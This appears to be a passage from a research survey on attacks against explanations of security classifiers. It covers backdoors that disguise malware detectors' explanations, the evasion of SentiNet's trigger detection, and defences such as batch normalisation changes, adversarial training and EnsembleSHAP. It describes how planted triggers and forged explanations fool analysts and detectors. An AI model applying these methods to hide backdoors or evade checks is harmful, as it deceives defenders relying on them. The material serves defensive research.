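Noppel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for malware classifiers. They planted a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Unlike an ordinary backdoor, which changes only the prediction, theirs also changed the explanation.

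The dataset contained 129,728 Android apps and matched the Tesseract collection in Melis and colleagues' study in its numbers of benign and malicious apps. The training apps dated from 2014 and the test apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector was a small neural network that took Drebin features as input, and plain gradients provided the explanations. The trigger was a set of network addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. For apps with the trigger, the target explanation consisted of the ten features most common in benign apps.

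The table gives averages over ten repetitions of the attack.

| | Original detector | Tampered detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 without the trigger | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision without the trigger | 0.659 | 0.574 |
| Recall without the trigger | 0.700 | 0.810 |
| F1 with the trigger | 0.680 | 0.001 |
| Triggered malware labelled benign because of the backdoor | none | 100% |
| Match between the top ten features and the attacker's ten, with the trigger | not reported | 0.999 |

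The tampered detector labelled every malicious app with the trigger as benign, and the top ten features in its explanations were almost always exactly the ones the attacker had chosen. The trigger made no real difference to the original detector, so the tampering caused the effect.

For one malicious app, the explanation without the trigger began with permission to display windows over other apps, followed by signs that the app reacted when other software was removed and that it created shortcuts. With the trigger, the explanation included internet access and the standard entries that let a user start an app from the phone's menu, and nothing in it would give an analyst a reason to investigate further.

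The tampering changed the detector's results on ordinary apps, although F1 hardly moved because a fall in precision offset a rise in recall. For every 1,000 malicious apps, the averages imply about 360 false alarms before the tampering and about 600 after it. Noppel and colleagues write that the tampered model favours benign labels, but higher recall with lower precision means that it labelled more apps malicious. A customer who tracked false alarms and had the original detector for comparison might have noticed the increase, though precision also varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

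Explanations for apps without the trigger changed only slightly. On average, the original and tampered detectors shared 88% of their top ten features.

The experiment covers only plain gradients, which are easier to attack in one respect because the attacker's ten features can appear in the explanation whether or not the app has them. With gradient times input, the attacker would have to add any missing features to the app. Noppel and colleagues attacked other types of explanation, but only on images.

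### SentiNet and the missing trigger

Some defences use explanations without an analyst. SentiNet looks for backdoor triggers in images. It uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influenced the model's prediction, cuts it out and pastes it onto clean images. If the pasted region changes the model's predictions for those images, it probably contains a trigger.

Noppel and colleagues tested SentiNet on CIFAR-10 photographs, using backdoors that changed the prediction but preserved the original explanation. In one example, the heat map highlighted a dog's head instead of the trigger square. SentiNet therefore cut out the wrong region and pasted a harmless piece of the image onto the other images.

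To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on SentiNet's measurements to separate images with the trigger from images without it. The classifier was at least 97% accurate for ordinary backdoors but at most 66.4% accurate for the disguised ones, where guessing would give 50%. SentiNet itself may do worse, because the classifier learned from labelled examples of the attack, whereas SentiNet is meant to find triggers without any.

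The failure came from the step that used the explanation. Pasting regions onto clean images is still a sensible test, and it could work if the regions came from something other than the model's own heat map, such as a systematic search of the whole image. That would take more computation, but an attacker couldn't evade it by controlling the explanation alone.

### How much control the attacker needs

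Noppel and colleagues assumed the attacker controlled the training process. This could happen if a company outsources training or downloads a finished model, or if an intruder replaces a model already in use. This assumption is much stronger than in an evasion attack, where the attacker controls only the file. Someone who can replace a detector may also have simpler ways to disable it, but the tampering would probably go unnoticed for longer if the detector failed only on the attacker's own malware.

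Manipulating explanations through the training data alone would require less access, but it has proved difficult. Noppel describes a master's thesis that managed it in some settings. The attacker had to alter all of the training data, and computing the alterations took a lot of processing. A different model of graphics card or a different order of training batches was enough to make the attack fail. Severi and colleagues' poisoning attacks on malware classifiers only had to change predictions, not explanations.

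Attacks also transfer poorly between explanation methods. Noppel and colleagues found some transfer between Grad-CAM and a related method that passes relevance backwards through the network, but an attack on one method generally didn't fool the others. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP, while those built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An attacker therefore needs to know which method the analyst uses, or to target several at once, which Noppel and colleagues expect to work but didn't test.

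All of these results come from research experiments, mostly on photographs and public datasets. They establish that the attacks are possible but can't show how often anyone uses them against a working security product.

### Defences against planted explanations

Attacks transfer poorly between explanation methods, so one defence is to use several. Noppel and Wressnegger report that averaging the methods' explanations makes them harder to manipulate. Treating disagreement between methods as a warning sign is less promising, because the methods often disagree on untampered classifiers too.

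Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2024), in *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning*, developed a defence against Noppel and colleagues' backdoors that needs no retraining. Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale signals using values learned during training. They found that these values help carry the backdoor. When the network is in use, their defence ignores the learned values and rescales each batch of images using that batch's own averages.

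The defence reportedly lowered the attacks' success rate by about 99% and the error in the explanations by about 91%. In one test on CIFAR-10 with Grad-CAM, the success rate of an attack that changed both the prediction and the explanation fell from 100% to 1%. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 10% to 84%. The defence was weaker for plain gradients. On photographs of traffic signs, an attack that preserved the gradient explanation still succeeded 57% of the time.

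An attacker who controls training could leave out the normalisation layers. Kadir and colleagues argue that avoiding the layers' learned values may not always work, because it can reduce accuracy on clean images. But in their experiments the attacks also succeeded on networks built without these layers, and they leave the defence of such networks for future work. The defence also depends on convolutional layers, so it would need changes to work on the Android detector, which had only two hidden layers, both fully connected.

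Kadir and colleagues also tested networks trained with a smoother activation function, and all three types of backdoor still worked. Smoothing limits how far a small change to the input can move an explanation, but it doesn't stop someone from training the network so that its explanations are false.

Other defences try to detect the tampering itself. Carmichael and Scheirer's 2023 method detects models like those of Slack and colleagues by comparing their behaviour on real and artificial samples, but Kumar and Kasyap (2026), in *Crushing the Evidence*, report that an attacker with full control of training can evade it. Noppel and colleagues noticed that their backdoors changed a network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do, which might help a defender who has an untampered copy for comparison.

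Noppel and Wressnegger expect that an existing remedy for ordinary backdoors, retraining on clean data and removing unneeded neurons, would also remove backdoors that change explanations. They are less sure about tampering that changes only the explanations. In their 2024 survey, they knew of no method for cleaning training data, models or inputs that was designed for explanation-aware attacks. Anders and colleagues' work did lead to a method for cleaning the explanation itself, by removing the part that points away from real data. According to Noppel and Wressnegger, this also works against altered models because it relies only on the dataset. Directions that point away from real data are probably harder to estimate for malware, because attackers keep producing samples unlike the old ones.

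A different approach is to check whether the explanation fits the prediction. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) describes such a check for language models that classify text and justify each label by quoting from the input. If the attacker also forges the justification, extra tests examine whether the quoted evidence supports the label on its own and whether different parts of the input lead to the same prediction. These tests recovered some of the ability to detect the attack, but not all of it.

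Judging by the tampered Android detector, the second of the two tests seems more useful for malware. The attacker's ten features are common in benign apps, so on their own they would probably produce a benign label and pass the first test. In the second test, removing the network addresses from the feature vector would also remove the trigger, and the detector would then usually recognise the malware. An analyst who doesn't know the trigger could remove one group of features at a time, such as all permissions or all addresses, and see whether the label changes. Untampered detectors will sometimes change their label in this test too, so the developer would first need to measure how often that happens on clean apps.

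Some mathematical guarantees also exist for altered inputs. A network with ReLU activations is linear within a small region around each input, so its plain gradient is constant there. A defender can calculate how far an attacker would have to move the input to leave that region. Noppel and Wressnegger note that this guarantee doesn't cover every explanation method. The guarantee is probably also of little use for Android features, because changing one feature from 0 to 1 is a large step that may well leave the region.

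Noppel and Wressnegger point out the more basic problem that protecting against one attacker can help another. A defender might require similar inputs with the same label to have similar explanations. This stops an attacker who preserves the label and changes the explanation, but doesn't constrain inputs whose label changes. Extending the rule to all similar inputs would cover those too, but would help an attacker who wants to change the label and preserve the explanation. Requiring explanations to change whenever the label does would expose that attacker, but would help one who is satisfied with any wrong explanation.

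The stricter stability rule may be reasonable for a malware detector that analysts use directly, since an attacker gains little there by preserving the explanation. But SHAP fingerprint detectors and SentiNet can catch an altered sample only if its explanation differs from that of a clean one, so making explanations more stable, for example through adversarial training on explanation-aware attacks, could make these detectors less effective.

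## Whether adversarial training keeps explanations stable

Developers use adversarial training to keep predictions correct under attack, but analysts who act on explanations need those to stay stable too. On small photographs, adversarial training largely keeps explanations stable, and it does so with less computation than methods designed to protect them. The evidence for security classifiers is thinner. One team measured how explanations change under attack and how much adversarial training helps predictions, but did not measure how explanations change after adversarial training.

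### Labels that hold while explanations move

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, published in July 2026, Mona Rajhans and Vishal Khawarey attacked random forests and XGBoost models. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. They used four datasets, which contain phishing addresses, general network traffic (UNSW-NB15), traffic from connected devices (NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021).

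The study uses five attacks. FGSM and PGD need gradients, so the researchers ran them only on a neural network. The three attacks on the tree models work by querying the model:

- ZOO changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount and estimates the gradient from the effect on the loss.
- Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.
- HopSkipJump sees only the predicted labels and searches along the decision boundary.

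The Robustness Index is the average accuracy as the attacker's budget rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. For explanations, Rajhans and Khawarey computed each sample's SHAP values before and after the attack. The drift $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the absolute change at budget $\varepsilon$, averaged over features and test samples. Their Explainability Stability Index is

$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon .$$

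The table gives both indices on a scale from 0 to 1, with the stability scores computed under ZOO.

| Dataset | XGBoost robustness, ZOO | XGBoost robustness, Square Attack | XGBoost stability | Random forest stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

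ZOO has almost no effect on XGBoost on three of the datasets, yet XGBoost's stability scores are only 0.06 to 0.16. The Square Attack column shows that the model isn't actually robust. A tree model's output is constant between one threshold and the next, so ZOO's tiny test changes usually have no effect and the estimated gradient is zero. The attack then amounts to adding random noise. Giving it more queries didn't help on the phishing data.

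Noise changed XGBoost's SHAP values on phishing addresses even though its accuracy stayed at about 98%. A correct label therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. This would be true even for a robust model, because SHAP values have to change whenever the score does, even if the score stays on the same side of the threshold.

If an attacker adds h2, h3 and h4 to the toy malware, for example, the label stays the same but their SHAP values change from 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2 to −0.15, −0.15 and −0.2. An analyst should want to see that change, because the app itself has changed. Drift measures count accurate changes like these together with misleading ones.

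### What the stability index measures

The index divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, so it reflects when the drift happens, not how large it is. Suppose one model's SHAP values move by 0.001 at every budget above zero, while another's drift rises steadily from 0 to 1. With the study's ten budgets and the trapezoidal rule it uses for robustness, the first model scores 0.056 and the second 0.5. The second is therefore rated far more stable, although its SHAP values end up moving a thousand times as far. A model whose explanations never moved would have no score, since the formula would divide zero by zero.

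XGBoost's score on HIKARI-2021, 0.056, is the lowest possible on this grid if drift never decreases. Its SHAP values had therefore probably reached their maximum drift at the smallest budget, 0.033 standard deviations. That is a useful warning about how little it takes to move them, but an analyst would also need to know how far they moved.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge the problem and give an example. Under Square Attack on HIKARI-2021, XGBoost's drift was about ten times the random forest's, but XGBoost got the better stability score (0.176 against 0.093) because its drift built up more gradually. Even the factor of ten is hard to interpret, since the SHAP values are in log-odds for XGBoost and in probabilities for the random forest.

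The comparison between the two model types is also fairly noisy. Over five random seeds per dataset, the random forest had the higher stability score under ZOO in 16 of 20 runs. The result was consistent on UNSW-NB15 but close to an even split on NF-ToN-IoT.

### Adversarial training without a second look at the explanations

Rajhans and Khawarey retrained their tree models on samples altered by Square Attack. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness to that attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The random forest improved from 0.184 to 0.340 on UNSW-NB15 but got slightly worse on the phishing data. They report no stability scores for the retrained models.

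Their earlier paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, has the same gap. The researchers retrained neural networks with FGSM samples making up a fifth of each batch, which raised the phishing detector's robustness to PGD from 0.72 to 0.87 and lowered its clean accuracy from 91% to 89%. But they report SHAP drift only for the original networks. Measuring drift on the retrained ones would take little extra work and would be the most direct evidence on whether adversarial training keeps explanations stable for security data.

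### Nine defences on small photographs

Hahnemann and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology measured explanations after adversarial training. They used Grad-CAM to explain how ResNet20, a small convolutional network, classified CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained three ordinary networks, each at least 91.6% accurate, and then fine-tuned copies with nine defences.

Three of the defences are ordinary adversarial training and ignore explanations. PGD training minimises the prediction error on altered images. TRADES minimises the error on clean images and adds a penalty when the predictions for a clean image $x$ and its altered copy $\tilde x$ differ:

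$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(\tilde x)\big).$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of prediction error. MART adds a penalty like that of TRADES to the error on altered images, but weights the penalty more heavily when the network is unsure of an image's correct class.

The researchers built an explanation-aware version of each, called X-PGD, X-TRADES and X-MART here. These train on explanation-aware attacks and penalise changes in the Grad-CAM map. The loss for X-PGD, for example, is

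$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(\tilde x),\,h_0(x)\big),$$

where $h$ is the explanation from the network in training, $h_0$ is the explanation from the original network, and $d$ is the mean squared difference between two maps.

The remaining three defences come from earlier work. Robust Attributional Regularization (RAR) also trains on attacks but compares the new network's explanations only with each other:

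$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(\tilde x),y\big)+\lambda\,d\big(h(x),\,h(\tilde x)\big).$$

The Cosine Robust Criterion (CRC) compares the explanations of clean images with those of randomly altered ones, which takes less computation but doesn't search for the worst case.

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces Adversarial Training on Explanations (ATEX). Penalising changes in a gradient explanation means computing gradients of gradients, which takes a lot of computation. ATEX avoids this by controlling only the predictions. It moves a training image a short way along its explanation, then sideways, at right angles to the explanation, and requires the prediction to stay the same during the sideways move. If the score doesn't change in any sideways direction, the surface of equal scores is flat there and the gradient can't change direction. ATEX therefore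 targets the curvature that Dombrowski and colleagues blamed for unstable explanations.

In the original tests, ATEX kept explanations more stable than a smoother activation function did. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale clothing pictures, Tang and colleagues tried to push the 50 most important pixels out of the explanation. At the largest attack budget, 70% of the top pixels stayed the same with ATEX and 48% with smoothing alone.

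### A model that always gives the same explanation

A network that produced the same heat map for every image would reduce the second term of RAR's loss to zero, because the maps for $x$ and $\tilde x$ would always match. EGAT's stability term would have the same weakness if its guidance term didn't also tie the map to the image. A malware detector could keep its explanations stable in the same way, by attributing every detection to the permission to send text messages. An attacker could not change that explanation, but it would be useless to an analyst because it would be the same for every flagged app.

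The explanation-aware versions of PGD training, TRADES and MART close the loophole by comparing the new explanations with those of the original network. The evaluation has to do the same, so Hahnemann and colleagues report measures of both kinds:

- The fooling rate is the share of attacked images whose explanation comes close to one the attacker chose, in this case a square. Seven people judged a sample of maps as close or not, and the researchers set the cut-off at the distance that best matched the majority's judgments.
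- Vulnerability is the average distance $d(h(\tilde x),h(x))$ between the explanations of an image before and after the attack, both from the defended network.
- Fidelity is the average distance $d(h_0(x),h(x))$ between the original and the defended network's explanations of the same clean image. Despite the name, a lower value means a closer match.

The network with one fixed heat map would have a perfect vulnerability score of 0. Its fooling rate would also be 0, unless the map happened to resemble the square, so only its fidelity score would show the problem.

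But none of the three measures tests whether an explanation is faithful to the network. Fidelity treats the original explanation as correct, which is questionable after adversarial training. If the training makes a network rely on different parts of the image, a faithful explanation should change. A network could also keep its old explanations while relying on something new, much as the curved toy detector depended on h1 without its explanation showing it.

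### Ordinary training does best overall

The table shows the results for an attack designed to turn the explanation into a square without changing the prediction. The explanation-aware methods and RAR used this attack in training. Each training time is for one pass through the data, measured with a similar attack that also changes the prediction.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Vulnerability | Fidelity | Seconds per pass |
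|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 | 0 | – |
| PGD training | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 | 0.044 | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.036 | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.047 | 95 |
| X-PGD | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 | 0.099 | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 | 0.045 | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 | 0.095 | 606 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 | 0.093 | 612 |
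| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 | 0.050 | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 | 0.108 | 120 |

Ordinary adversarial training cut the fooling rate from nearly 100% to almost zero, in about a sixth of the time the explanation-aware versions took. Its explanations of clean images also stayed fairly close to the originals, so it didn't achieve stability by giving every image the same map. The difference in total training time is even larger for ATEX, which needs 200 passes, compared with ten for ordinary training. At these speeds, ATEX takes about 42 hours and PGD training takes a quarter of an hour.

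These are strong tests by the standards of this field. The researchers tuned the attack separately for every defended network and ran it for 500 steps. The attack took only a few steps to manipulate the prediction but at least 200 to manipulate the explanation, so a shorter attack would have made all the defences look better.

The drawback is lower clean accuracy, which fell from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. X-TRADES, trained only on attacks that leave the prediction unchanged, lost less than four points and resisted the attack just as well. But against an ordinary attack on the prediction, it classified just 9.6% of images correctly, compared with 41.2% for TRADES. When X-TRADES trained on attacks that change both the prediction and the explanation, its advantage in clean accuracy over TRADES shrank to less than two points. Together, these results seem consistent with the paper's conclusion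 that explanation-aware training brings little or no benefit. Ordinary TRADES is the better choice of the two for a malware detector, which has to resist evasion first.

Ordinary training also did well when the attacker had no particular target and tried to move the explanation as far as possible. Vulnerability fell from 0.329 to between 0.017 and 0.023, compared with 0.098 for ATEX and 0.175 for CRC.

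### Protecting predictions seems to protect explanations

Hahnemann and colleagues do not settle why ordinary training works so well, but their transfer tests may help explain it. The table gives the fooling rate for the same attack on the explanation, broken down by the kind of attack each method used in training.

| Method | Trained on attacks on the prediction | Trained on attacks on both | Trained on attacks on the explanation |
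|---|---|---|---|
| X-PGD | 0.2% | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| X-TRADES | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| X-MART | 0.2% | 0.0% | 69.2% |
| RAR | 0.2% | 0.4% | 98.3% |

All four methods resisted the attack when their training included attempts to change the prediction. Without those attempts, three of them failed, even though they had trained on the same attack they were tested against. The researchers attribute these failures to their search for training settings, which found none that worked for those three.

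Curvature may explain why networks that resist attacks also have more stable explanations. Tang and colleagues note that the plain gradient, used as an explanation, lies along the same line as a one-step attack on the prediction. If the gradient turns sharply near an image, the best direction for an attack changes from point to point, and training against one direction leaves the network vulnerable to others. A network that withstands attacks in all directions probably has a flatter surface, which makes its explanations change less. This argument fits the plain gradient better than Grad-CAM, which also depends on the activations inside the network.

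The protection also held when the attacker's target differed from the one used in training. Networks trained against a map that highlights the left half of the image resisted attempts to highlight the right half, and vice versa. The fooling rate never exceeded 1%.

Predictions remained much easier to attack than explanations. When the attacker tried to change the label and preserve the explanation, networks with ordinary adversarial training classified only 31% to 38% of images correctly. Accuracy was 41% to 49% under an attack that ignored the explanation. Hahnemann and colleagues write that the first attack seems no harder to defend against than the second. But the first attack also changes the label, so an attacker free to ignore the explanation should do at least as well. The attack on predictions alone was therefore weaker than it could have been, and the networks' true robust accuracy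 is at most 31% to 38%.

The results are also relevant to the concern that stable explanations make SHAP fingerprint detectors and SentiNet less effective. Under the ordinary attack on predictions, vulnerability fell from 0.061 without a defence to about 0.035 with adversarial training. Part of the fall comes from images whose label the attack no longer changed, which a detector doesn't need to catch. The published averages don't separate these images from the successful attacks, so they can't show how much harder detection becomes.

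### Why the result may not carry over to malware and traffic

The findings on security data and on photographs are compatible. XGBoost kept its labels under ZOO because the attack was badly suited to trees, not because training had made the model robust. The CIFAR-10 networks kept their explanations after training that made them harder to attack. The attacks also differed, since ZOO and Square Attack were designed only to change the label and moved the SHAP values as a side effect, whereas the Karlsruhe attacks targeted the explanation directly.

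Vulnerability and the stability index can't be compared directly, because vulnerability is a distance between explanations and the index has no fixed scale. The drift $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ used in the index is much closer to vulnerability. Comparing this drift for XGBoost before and after retraining would show whether a result similar to the one on photographs holds for tree models.

There are good reasons to doubt that adversarial training keeps explanations stable for security classifiers. The image attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, and a smooth network can keep its explanation nearly constant under such a small change. Adding a feature to an Android app is a much larger change. In the toy detector, adding h1 flips its SHAP value from +1.5 to −1.5, so an explanation that stayed at +1.5 would be false. Adversarial training could reduce the flip only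 by shrinking h1's weight.

A tree model's SHAP values jump when a feature crosses a threshold, however small the change. Retraining on altered samples moves the thresholds but does not remove them. Grad-CAM also cannot explain tree models.

Bostani and colleagues found that a detector trained on one realistic Android attack could remain almost as vulnerable to another as it was before. If stable explanations are a by-product of robust predictions, an attacker who uses features the training did not cover may be able to change the explanation as well as the label.

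Averages over all features can hide the damage. On a detector with 10,000 features, an attacker who replaced the top ten might change only 20 attributions, or 0.2% of the total, and the mean drift could stay small. An analyst who reads only the top ten would see a completely different explanation. A better measure for that analyst is the overlap between the top ten before and after an attack, which Noppel and colleagues used for their Android detector.

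Finally, adversarial training deals only with altered inputs, so it offers no protection against the planted explanations described in the previous section.

### A guarantee for one kind of ensemble

All the results so far come from particular attacks, and a better attack could overturn them. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, prove a limit on what any attacker who alters at most $T$ features can hide. The proof applies only to random subspace ensembles. Such an ensemble makes many copies of the input, keeps $k$ randomly chosen features of the $d$ in each copy, masks the rest, and uses a base model to classify every copy. The majority vote is the final prediction.

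An attacker who alters a few features can influence only the copies that contain at least one of them, so a clear majority is hard to overturn. EnsembleSHAP uses the same votes to explain the result. The importance of feature $i$ for the predicted label $\hat y$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac1d\,\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat y\;\big|\;i\in z\big),$$

where $z$ is a random selection of features and $h(z)$ is the base model's vote. In words, it is the share of votes for $\hat y$ among the copies that include feature $i$, divided by the number of features. The scores add up to the total share of votes for $\hat y$, and they rank the features in the same order as the ensemble's Shapley values would.

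If an attack succeeds in changing the label, the guarantee gives a minimum number of altered features that must be among the $e$ most important features. The attacker needs to gain votes for the new label and can gain them only in copies that contain an altered feature. Each vote gained raises the scores of the altered features in that copy. An unaltered feature's score rises only when it is in the same copy as an altered one.

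In the simplest case, each copy keeps a single feature. Suppose there are 20 features, with 12 votes for malware and 8 for benign. An attacker who alters three features can change the vote to 9 for malware and 11 for benign. The three altered features then have the highest possible score for "benign", but so do the eight that voted benign from the start. The guarantee ensures that a list of the top 11 features includes all three altered ones, but it doesn't identify them, and a list of only three might include none of them.

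It also does not cover an attacker who keeps the label and changes the explanation, which is the attack in the main Karlsruhe table. Wang and Jia note that earlier theoretical work mostly covers this kind of attack and neglects attacks that change the label while preserving the explanation.

They tested the guarantee on text and images. For images, each small patch counts as one feature, and the list contains the top 5% of patches. If the attacker alters one patch of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the list is guaranteed to include that patch in about 90% of cases. If the attacker alters five, the list is guaranteed to include 64% of them on average. The vote shares are estimated from random copies, so each guarantee holds with a stated confidence, which is 99% by default in the text experiments.

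In practice, the method often finds more than it guarantees. In film reviews with a planted trigger word, its five top-ranked words included 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for ordinary Shapley values. The comparison is a little unfair because the Shapley values explained the base model, as computing them for the ensemble would have taken far too long.

### What the guarantee costs

Producing the explanation takes only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds per text, because the ensemble has already collected the votes. Computing the guarantee takes another 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The ensemble itself needs much more computation, because it classified 1,000 copies of each text for a prediction and 10,000 for the guarantee. Even a classifier as fast as XAI-SDN's random forest would need 15 milliseconds to classify 10,000 copies of a flow, which is 150 times the limit mentioned earlier for intrusion detection.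 A developer could use the method only on files or flows already under review, but it would then no longer help with evasions that nobody reviews.

Masking also lowers accuracy, because each vote is based on only a small part of the input. The image ensembles masked 95% of the patches, and the one for CIFAR-10 was only 72% accurate on clean photographs. Hahnemann and colleagues' much smaller network was more accurate than that even after ordinary adversarial training. Masking less would leave more of the input in each copy but weaken the guarantee, since more copies would contain an altered feature.

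Wang and Jia report no tests on malware or network traffic, where both problems could be worse. At the same masking rate, an average copy of an Android app with 50 Drebin features would keep two or three of them. The number of altered features is also hard to limit, because one edit to an app or packet can change many at once.

Grouping features might help. Wang and Jia already treat image patches, and in one experiment ten-word passages, as single features. A malware developer could group all the features that come from one software library, so that inserting a library counted as one change. The guarantee would then depend on how many groups an attacker can change, and code transplanted from a benign app may well affect several.
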